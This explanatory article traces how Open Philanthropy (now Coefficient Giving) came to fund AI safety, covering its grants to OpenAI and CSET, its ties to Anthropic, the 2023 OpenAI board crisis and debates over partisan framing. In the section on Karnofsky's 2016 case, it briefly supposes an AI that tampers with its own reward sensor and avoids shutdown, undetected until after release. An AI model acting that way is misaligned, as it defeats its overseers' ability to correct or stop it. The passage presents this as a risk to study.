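# Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and the political framing of AI safety

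## The movement, the funder and the charge of partisanship

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is an American philanthropic organization that advises wealthy donors and directs their grants. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, meaning work to prevent severe accidents, misuse or loss of control from advanced artificial intelligence. It grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good.

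Since 2015, Open Philanthropy, the groups it funds and their allies have tried to persuade governments and the public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics accuse them of serving one political camp but disagree about which one. The dispute is partly about facts, such as who pays and who decides, and partly about what "leaning to one party" would mean for groups that mostly cannot take part in elections.

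### Effective altruism and its turn toward AI

The movement's founding argument comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. According to an AFP explainer in The Standard, Singer argued in 1972 that if people should ruin their clothes to save a drowning child, they should also give up larger sums to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which researches how much good individual charities do per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least 10 percent of their income.

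Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports the movement, told AFP that its three big causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which he called the most controversial. AI falls under catastrophic risk. The case for working on it relies on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If future people count and there could be very many of them, even a small cut in existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future) may be worth more than a large benefit today.

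The worry about AI is older than the movement. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He first meant to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and the institute turned to the dangers in 2005. A community of self-described rationalists formed around his writing and overlapped heavily with EA. Campos and Schiff say that people from EA took over the lead in 2015 and 2016. They were less pessimistic than Yudkowsky's circle, expected AI to improve gradually, and saw more use in working with companies and governments. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the field shifted much of its attention from technical research to policy. Framing then began to matter a great deal, because what kind of problem people take AI to be affects whose job they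 think it is to solve it.

Open Philanthropy came to AI through a general test for choosing causes. It considered how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money others already spend on it, and how much a donor could change. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, applied the test to AI in an essay for Coefficient Giving (2025). He wrote that companies get the rewards of faster progress immediately, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people, so competition leads companies to spend too little on safety. This market-failure argument is not partisan, but it makes outside intervention the natural remedy, and people who distrust regulation will react to it differently from those who don't.

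The test is weaker for extinction. Campos and Schiff point out that extinction is by definition unique, so funders have no past cases to learn from and must rely on indirect indicators, which they pick according to their prior views of how AI will develop. An AI safety funder mostly can't show skeptics a number comparable to a malaria charity's count of deaths, so they may suspect that something other than evidence guides the grants.

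### How the funder works

Cari Tuna, a former journalist, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, set out in 2010 to give away most of their fortune. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's center on philanthropy and civil society, that they chose to partner with GiveWell rather than hire staff for their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the partnership began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a project to look for the best giving opportunity in any field, and became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014.

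Open Philanthropy left GiveWell in June 2017. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that the two groups used different criteria and by 2016 shared few staff. He also wanted to protect GiveWell's reputation as "relatively non-controversial" from Open Philanthropy's more debatable work. He made the new organization a limited liability company (LLC) rather than a private foundation. The donors gave up a tax deduction on running expenses in exchange for the freedom to recommend investments, gifts to advocacy groups and, potentially, political contributions, such as support for district attorney candidates who favored criminal justice reform. Karnofsky expected the vast majority of grants to remain ordinary charitable ones.

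Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how it makes a typical grant. A staff investigator finds a possible grantee, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they are interested, the investigator spends one to three months looking into the grant and asks for around 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator's manager and senior leadership then review a longer write-up and decide whether to recommend the grant. The LLC generally sends the recommendation to a body that holds the money, rather than paying the grant itself. That body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which a donor proposes gifts), does its own legal checks before it approves and pays the grant. The investigator usually checks in every six months or so after payment.

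The adviser and the payers are legally separate, but the separation is thin in practice. The payers have funded more than 99.5 percent of the grants that the adviser's leadership had conditionally approved, and most of the exceptions came at the grantee's request. The donors also help govern the adviser. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna as chair of the LLC's board and Moskovitz as a member, alongside Hassenfeld and Berger. Under an older Open Philanthropy rule, at least 90 percent of a program officer's grantmaking had to be work that Karnofsky and Tuna could easily imagine supporting if they knew more, and up to 10 percent was exempt from that test. Staff therefore have wide freedom over single grants, but the donors can stop funding a whole field, as Good Ventures did with several in 2024.

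### The new name

Berger said the organization changed its name to help it grow beyond one couple's money and attract many more donors. Donors other than Good Ventures had given over $100 million on its advice in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. It turned its old program areas into funds that any large donor could join. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) adds that outsiders treated Open Philanthropy as another name for Good Ventures, and that "open" no longer fitted. In its early years the organization had published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but it stopped doing so as it grew.

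Some people also confused Open Philanthropy with other organizations. A staff member's post on EA's online forum, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, mentions journalists who thought it was part of OpenAI and would-be grantees who mistook it for the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's network. The post also says that the organization's relationship with EA would not change.

### How much money, and from how few sources

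Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. Just over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, so Good Ventures supplied roughly four-fifths of the total.

Most of the money has gone to causes other than AI, so it is inaccurate to describe the organization as mainly an AI lobby. The largest share of the couple's giving has gone to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts all of GiveWell's grants in 2025 at $418 million.

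Within AI safety, though, it towers over everyone else. Campos and Schiff give a cumulative total of $330 million by 2023. An Associated Press interview, The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free...*, put the total at more than $580 million in November 2025. Berger's letter says that grants for technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Rough estimates for the whole field, drawn from public grant lists and the funders' own announcements, look like this:

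| Funder | Source of money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit's own funds | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
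| Manifund | Donors to an open grant platform | $6M | $6M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | A training nonprofit's own funds | $0 | $4M |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about three quarters of the money in 2025 and would supply a little over half in 2026. These shares are imprecise, partly because some funders give to one another, so the same dollar can be counted twice. The $400 million covers every public grant from two of Coefficient's funds, one of which also pays for EA groups and work on other catastrophic risks, and it excludes unpublished grants. That may be why it is hard to reconcile with the Associated Press total, which would otherwise imply that most of a decade's giving happened in one year. The $1 billion is a forecast, and Berger warned in March 2026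 that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of the biggest political donors of 2022, was becoming a funder on a scale similar to Open Philanthropy's. He backed EA causes through the FTX Future Fund. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a student paper hostile to the movement, reports that Longview alone received $17.9 million from the fund. FTX and the fund collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. The collapse left AI safety groups that Open Philanthropy turned down with few other funders of similar size.

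Coefficient Giving has acknowledged the problem, telling prospective donors that it and Good Ventures make up a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and that others could correct its blind spots. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their budget from any one source. The dependence extends to journalism about the field. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the outlet's primary funder.

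New money may reduce the field's dependence on one couple. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, went public in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* estimates that the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity is worth $112 billion. That is about five times the roughly $21 billion that Forbes India counted a year earlier in Moskovitz's fortune and Good Ventures' assets together. The pledges may not all become grants, and many employees cannot sell most of their shares until spring. If the money does arrive, the field will depend more on people who got rich from building AI, which raises a different worry about independence.

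### What US law allows

American law sets different limits on political activity for different types of organization. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code offers its donors a tax deduction and in return may not support or oppose any candidate for office. It may publish research, brief officials, train people for government jobs and do a limited amount of lobbying, which means urging legislators to vote a certain way on a bill. The rules are stricter for a private foundation such as Good Ventures, which owes a penalty tax on money it spends or earmarks for lobbying but may give general support to a charity that lobbies.

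A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" group, the usual form for an advocacy organization, may lobby for its cause without limit. It may also back candidates if that is not its primary activity. Donations to it are not tax-deductible, and it generally does not have to name its donors publicly. Coefficient Giving has a 501(c)(4) affiliate, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money to elect or defeat candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. When a 501(c)(4) donates to a super PAC, the public report lists the group, but the people who gave money to the group may stay unknown.

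The law bars charities from endorsing candidates, so the lack of an endorsement is weak evidence about a charity's political sympathies.

### Five meanings of "partisan"

When somebody says that a funder or its grantees lean toward one party, the claim could be about any of the following.

- The staff's own politics: how they vote, and to whom they give their own money. Surveys of EA's members find far more people on the left than on the right.
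- Who receives grants, which one can count by looking at the recipients' known affiliations.
- Which policies the grantees promote, and whether one party's legislators support them much more than the other's.
- Whose officials the grantees work with. This depends heavily on who holds office at the time.
- How outsiders see them. Reputation can rest on any of the other four, or on a mistake. A mix-up with Soros's foundations could by itself give a funder a left-wing name.

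Public arguments often move from one of these to another. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* listed Open Philanthropy's past grants for criminal justice reform, including $11.75 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice, a progressive group that wants alternatives to prison. The list is strong evidence that the grant recipients in that field leaned left. A spokesperson replied that the projects aimed to improve public safety, reduce government spending and keep families together, and that Open Philanthropy stopped making such grants in 2021. The reply does not address the recipients' politics, but it does limit what the list can show about AI grants, which other staff made for other purposes, several of them years later.

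An invented case shows how much the five can differ. A charity runs a program, the Lantern Fellowship, that pays ten engineers a year to advise members of Congress on AI. Seven of its eight staff vote Democratic. They choose fellows by a technical exam, and the ten winners are four Democrats, three Republicans and three people with no party. The fellows promote a bill on security standards for AI laboratories that has sponsors from both parties. Seven fellows work in Republican offices because Republicans hold the majority and run the relevant committees. Then a reporter discovers that the program's main donor gives to Democrats and calls Lantern a liberal operation in the headline.

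Lantern's staff and reputation now lean left, its alliances lean right, its policies lean neither way, and its fellows are split almost evenly. Critics on either side can therefore cite a true figure against it. These measures can also affect one another. If Republican offices read the headline and stop taking fellows, next year's class will work mostly for Democrats, and Lantern's alliances will match its reputation even though nobody there has changed their vote or a policy.

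The damaging accusation would be that the staff's politics determine who gets in or what the fellows recommend. Settling that would take more than a head count. It would require evidence on whether Lantern rejected conservatives who had scored as well on the exam as the people it accepted, or dropped a proposal because of which party supported it.

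## The first AI grants and the ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it made its first AI grants, had earlier criticized the field's main charity, Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Writing for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky agreed that AI carried enormous risks and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject, but he didn't see the Institute as a strong opportunity for donors.

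Karnofsky published his full criticism in 2012 on the rationalists' forum LessWrong. The Institute wanted to define goals that matched human values so well that people could safely give them to a machine far more intelligent than themselves. He thought this extremely dangerous, and put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.

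He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called software like this a "tool", in contrast to an "agent", which would carry out the highest-scoring action itself. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. He also doubted that AI would jump suddenly to superhuman ability, and thought that if weaker systems changed the world first, theory written in 2012 would probably be irrelevant. The organization itself didn't impress him, because it had few strong endorsements and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

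Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. He rejected that reasoning but found extinction risk a promising area for philanthropy.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that computer scientists ignored the Institute because they had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. His *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from Open Philanthropy, recounts how he gave up this assumption. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the risks, but were uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious.

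In 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the Institute. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it drew a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his tool argument against the book. The growing excitement about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. In 2015, a conference in Puerto Rico organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risks, convinced him that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist.

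He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he decided to give more weight to arguments that EA's members took seriously. That was a reasonable response to what he had seen, but it is weaker evidence that the risk is real, because researchers who haven't considered an argument have neither refuted nor confirmed it.

Karnofsky's change of mind mattered because Open Philanthropy deliberately gave its leaders' personal judgment a lot of weight. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he called his shift from skeptic to advocate a major factor in the organization's decision to work on AI.

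### The case for AI as a cause

Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015. That August it gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute so that a research competition funded mainly by Elon Musk could support more projects, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). A year later Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for a much bigger commitment, based on the organization's three usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

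The importance of AI risk as a cause depended on what Karnofsky called transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave it at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. Karnofsky feared that people would misuse it or that it would cause a catastrophic accident. As an example of an accident, he described a system that learns by maximizing a reward signal. Once capable enough, it might tamper with its own reward sensor and avoid being shut down, because both would keep the signal high. Tests might not reveal the problem if the system only found this strategy after release.

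Because a 10 percent chance is not tiny, Karnofsky could make this argument without accepting the one he had rejected in 2012. But the 10 percent was the chance that transformative AI would arrive. He gave no figure for the chance of a catastrophe, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall. A skeptic could therefore accept his forecast and still doubt that the cause deserved so much priority.

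The evidence that the field was neglected was easier to check. Open Philanthropy's earlier write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year. Researchers had applied to the Future of Life Institute for nearly $100 million, about ten times what Musk had donated. But Karnofsky conceded that well-funded AI companies might do all the relevant work themselves.

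His biggest reservation had been tractability, since transformative AI might be more than a century away. He now thought that researchers could already work on concrete technical problems, and that philanthropy was good at supporting a young field for a long time. To test these views, staff asked 35 AI researchers to talk, and 25 agreed. Staff met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers whom they suspected of being highly skeptical declined, so the sample probably understated the field's skepticism.

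### A technical problem or a political one

The two texts treated AI risk mainly as a research problem, and policy as something to study before acting. In 2015 Open Philanthropy judged that advocating regulation would be premature because the risks and the policy options were both poorly understood. Staff also expected technical research to reduce the demand for regulation, because others would see less need for government to step in if computer scientists seemed to be taking the risks seriously.

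In 2016, Karnofsky thought that regulating AI then could slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He worried that people Open Philanthropy paid to study misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, which would make bad regulation more likely. He was interested in funding independent analysis of whether governments should intervene, even if the analysts only ever argued against intervention.

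Alarmist media coverage worried him for similar reasons. He believed efforts to publicize AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate coverage, which could lead to hasty rules and turn AI researchers against the subject. He wanted his organization to keep talking about AI's benefits, which he expected to outweigh the harms.

Open Philanthropy took misuse by states seriously from the start. Its 2015 write-up covers mass surveillance, social control, automated military strategy and the risk that one country's expected progress in AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence. Staff thought these dangers could be as important as losing control of an AI, and that they had been studied less. They credited much of this thinking to Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Silicon Valley lab of the Chinese company Baidu and a science adviser to Open Philanthropy. Amodei, who later became chief executive of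 Anthropic, reviewed and approved the key passages.

None of this favored a political party, and the risk of an AI catastrophe was not a partisan issue in the United States in 2016. Opposition to early regulation was, if anything, closer to conservative and industry views, while people in both parties worried about surveillance and authoritarian power.

The framing was still political in a broader sense. Karnofsky gave job losses and inequality lower priority because he expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract other funders. These reasons are coherent, but someone whose politics center on workers or inequality would probably choose differently. Advising against regulation is also a political position, even when the reason is caution. Karnofsky also had a tactical interest in giving that advice, because he needed the cooperation of AI researchers who disliked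 regulation.

These texts are a poor guide to Open Philanthropy's later policy views. Its *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* presents the texts as early work and encourages readers to rely on newer writing.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. The $10 million a year was about ten times the annual budget of either of the two older institutes.

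Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI more to gain influence than to fund research. In *OpenAI General Support* (2017), its staff wrote that "the case for this grant hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to push for close study of future policy problems and for more alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

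Open Philanthropy's staff thought transformative AI might come soon. If it did, they expected a company building it to have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on safety. They wanted to be closely involved with such a company before they knew which problems would come up. Only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seemed to fit.

One objection to the grant is that it could speed up the technology Open Philanthropy feared, because the money was general support for an organization that mostly worked on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy accepted a small chance of very large impact in exchange for a good position. It planned to ask later whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Outsiders can't easily tell, partly because OpenAI already employed prominent safety researchers before the grant.

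Dario Amodei, who had moved from Baidu, and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the grant page that both were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also explained that its staff had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of their technical advisers, but did not specify which advisers. If they included Amodei or Christiano, OpenAI employees helped persuade the funder that OpenAI was one of only two companies worth this kind of grant.

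### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018, and both siblings became vice presidents. Dario Amodei left at the end of 2020 after disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership over its direction and approach to safety. In 2021 he, his sister and several colleagues founded Anthropic, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president. Christiano left OpenAI separately and started a research nonprofit. Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board the same year.

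Much of Anthropic's early money came from people close to EA. Jaan Tallinn led the first investment round of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part as an individual, not through an Open Philanthropy grant. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in 2022, and their bankruptcy estate later sold that stake. Moskovitz has since moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle, so he can no longer profit from it personally, but a higher share price could still give his philanthropy more money to donate.

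Karnofsky has a closer connection through his marriage to Anthropic's president. 80,000 Hours, an EA career-advice group and Open Philanthropy grantee, told listeners in its introduction to an interview with him that the marriage gave him conflicts of interest. He has publicly acknowledged a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter. He joined Anthropic in 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *Holden Karnofsky*.

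Even if Anthropic's co-founders honor their pledge, they would keep an estimated $4 billion each on average. The ties are to a company, so they don't show a party lean, but they helped critics argue that safety advocates seek rules that benefit Anthropic. The company's political donations later made the ties more contentious.

### The November 2023 board crisis

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had agreed to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

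Many news outlets attributed Altman's firing to effective altruism. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm had backed OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of EA. Two of the four directors who voted against Altman had ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining a Georgetown University center that it funded, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of a leading EA charity. Toner had recently angered Altman by co-writing a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavorably with Anthropic's. After the firing, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic.

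Ties to EA don't fully explain the vote to remove Altman. The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so a majority required all four of the others. Two of those four, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, had no comparable ties to EA. In sworn testimony in 2025, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever also recalled that Toner was the most supportive of the merger, which she disputed.

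Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the removal for OpenAI, attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation.

The evidence therefore points more to distrust of Altman than to EA ideology as the main cause. The two are hard to separate completely. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and a director who feared a catastrophe would take such inaccuracies more seriously. EA may well have affected how two directors weighed Altman's conduct, but it can't explain why the other two joined them.

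The outcome also counts against the reasoning behind the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy had valued a board seat as a way to influence safety at a leading company, though it had none by 2023. When the directors used their strongest formal power, employees and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, made them reverse the decision within days.

### The conflict-of-interest criticism

Critics inside EA have made a more careful complaint that doesn't depend on a plot or bad faith. They point out that Karnofsky led an organization that gave $30 million to OpenAI, where his future brother-in-law Dario Amodei worked, and that the Amodeis' senior jobs there probably helped them raise money for Anthropic. They argue that nobody's judgment is reliable under a conflict of interest this strong, so a funder needs rules that don't depend on trusting the person.

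Critics were also unhappy with how Open Philanthropy handled disclosure. In August 2017, five months after it published the OpenAI page, it generally stopped publishing staff members' relationships with grantees and removed most of the old disclosures. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives as a reason that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. The organization kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed in order to understand a grant. Staff still had to report conflicts internally, but critics objected that the organization did not require them to withdraw from the grant decision.

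Privacy is a reasonable argument for not disclosing a minor friendship, but a much weaker one when the grant is large or the relationship involves the head of the organization. Internal review may work well, but outsiders cannot check it. They can debate the OpenAI grant in detail only because Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationships.

Karnofsky replies that the policies he advocates would mostly lower the value of his family's shares, if they affected it at all, though he has said he doesn't expect everyone to find this reassuring. His claim is plausible for rules that would slow every AI company, but less so for rules that a rich company could afford more easily than its rivals. His departure ended his conflict of interest as a grantmaker. Moskovitz remains on Coefficient Giving's board, and the organization still funds policy groups whose proposals could affect Anthropic's value.

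## Georgetown's security center and the China framing

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year, $55 million grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. The grant was almost twice what Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI. In *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*, the university promised nonpartisan analysis of how emerging technologies affect national security.

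CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. He had also worked for years in global health, and Open Philanthropy's staff believed he broadly shared their interest in doing as much good as possible with limited money. His early colleagues included William Hannas, who had analyzed Chinese science and technology for the CIA, and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official. Helen Toner, the former Open Philanthropy analyst who later joined OpenAI's board, had studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing.

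CSET would present AI to Washington as a matter of national security. That made it a concern for defense, intelligence and trade officials, whom both parties take seriously, so a new think tank could hope that either party would listen. The framing gives less attention to AI's effects on workers or civil rights, and it encourages people to ask whether the United States is ahead of China.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose this audience

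Open Philanthropy wanted to make security officials more cautious about racing. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, its staff wrote that these officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or an arms race, and that the "single-minded pursuit" of it could make such dangers much worse. They took this view partly from Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary.

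They still feared that CSET's work might encourage premature regulation, and they knew the center depended heavily on Matheny. They wrote that they would need to reconsider their support if he left.

Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, later explained the thinking behind its policy grants in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), which begins with a success from 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had paid for a study of what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, then helped them write a law. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

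AI offered no such obvious goal. Muehlhauser was often unsure whether a policy would do good or harm, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. In his example, a $1 million grant that has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise achieves nothing, has an expected value of 40 units. If there is also a 20 percent chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20.

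Muehlhauser therefore put much of the money into research, training and advice, and he named CSET as a source of advice on technology competition between great powers. Of the 37 grants on Open Philanthropy's list, 12 went to American organizations that work on security or foreign policy.

### What CSET published about chips

AI chips are processors designed to train and run AI systems. Saif Khan, a research fellow at CSET, studied where China depended on other countries to make them. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) identified photolithography, the process that prints circuit patterns onto silicon, as the main choke point. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the most advanced machines, which cost more than $100 million each. Japan's Nikon was ASML's only competitor in the next most advanced type.

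Khan wrote that if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly withheld their advanced tools, Chinese factories would eventually be unable to make chips with features smaller than about 90 nanometers. Leading AI chips used 16 nanometers or less. He thought China was very unlikely to build a competitive lithography industry within ten years.

Khan's proposal would still have let China buy finished chips from abroad. Controls on chipmaking tools would keep it dependent on those imports, giving the United States and its allies leverage. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, published in January 2021, likewise recommended "maintaining China's advanced chip dependence". Khan acknowledged that toolmakers would lose revenue and might move operations abroad, and that China could retaliate.

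This work was useful to officials who wanted to preserve an American lead, although the original hope had been to make them less preoccupied with one. Muehlhauser evidently saw no conflict. In 2020 he listed Khan's research on chip supply chains among the work that had probably made a good outcome more likely, along with several papers on how rival countries could cooperate on AI.

### From CSET to the October 2022 rule

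On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's ability to obtain advanced chips, build supercomputers and manufacture advanced semiconductors. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the policy stopped Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, from selling their high-end products in China. Experts interviewed for Swanson's *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology* (2022) thought the rules were the broadest export controls in a decade.

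Several people from CSET worked for the Biden administration:

| Person | Role at CSET | Government posts |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Oversaw technology and national security policy at the National Security Council and the White House science office |
| Tarun Chhabra | Senior fellow | Senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council |
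| Saif Khan | Research fellow | Director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; later counselor to the commerce secretary |
| Ben Buchanan | Founding faculty fellow | White House special adviser on AI |

Khan also advised the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, according to IFP, the think tank where he now works. A Republican majority created that committee, so his government career wasn't limited to one party's institutions.

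The money, the publications and the staff moves are all on record, as is the direct involvement of two people from CSET in planning the controls. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, a WIRED article, describes a 2022 breakfast at which Chhabra and Matheny told Alan Estevez, the new head of export controls at the Commerce Department, that they were planning something big and would need his help. Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's skill and determination were central to the policy. Estevez recalled arguing with him all the time, though not about the overall direction.

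It is harder to show that CSET's research caused the rule. Khan's reports match the restrictions on manufacturing tools much better than the ban on selling advanced chips. The ban gave up some of the dependence he had wanted to preserve. Matheny was a senior intelligence official before CSET existed and might well have reached the White House without it. Nunn said publicly that the 1991 study had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators, whereas the accounts of the chip rule give more credit to individuals than to research papers.

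Others also wanted tougher controls. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) calls Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, an architect of the policy. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese telecom company Huawei. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), both parties in Congress cheered the new controls and Republicans wanted more. Some tightening was therefore likely even without CSET, though its people probably helped get the 2022 rule written faster and with better technical knowledge.

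Nor does this record show that Open Philanthropy asked for chip controls. It did keep paying after Matheny left for the White House in 2021, with a further $38.9 million that August, which took its three grants to about $102 million. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in 2023 that CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. A CSET spokesperson, Tessa Baker, replied that the center had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. The funder's influence was probably strongest at the beginning, when it chose the subject and backed the director. (Matheny went on to run RAND, a much older think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded.)

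### Did the framing feed an arms race?

Critics on the left and people who favor cooperation with China object to treating AI as a contest between countries. They argue that if each government believes second place is dangerous, each has a reason to cut safety testing. Export controls may also persuade Chinese leaders that the real aim of the United States is to hold China back, making it harder to agree on limits that would protect both countries. Critics on the left add that the framing favors military spending and gives companies an argument against regulation, since they can describe any rule as helping China.

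China retaliated against the controls. The Wire China describes a cycle in which China restricted American access to a growing number of critical minerals and rare earths. Khan had warned of retaliation in 2019, and Open Philanthropy had warned of arms-race dynamics in the grant that created CSET, his employer. It is fair to ask why CSET's best-known contribution to policy favored competition.

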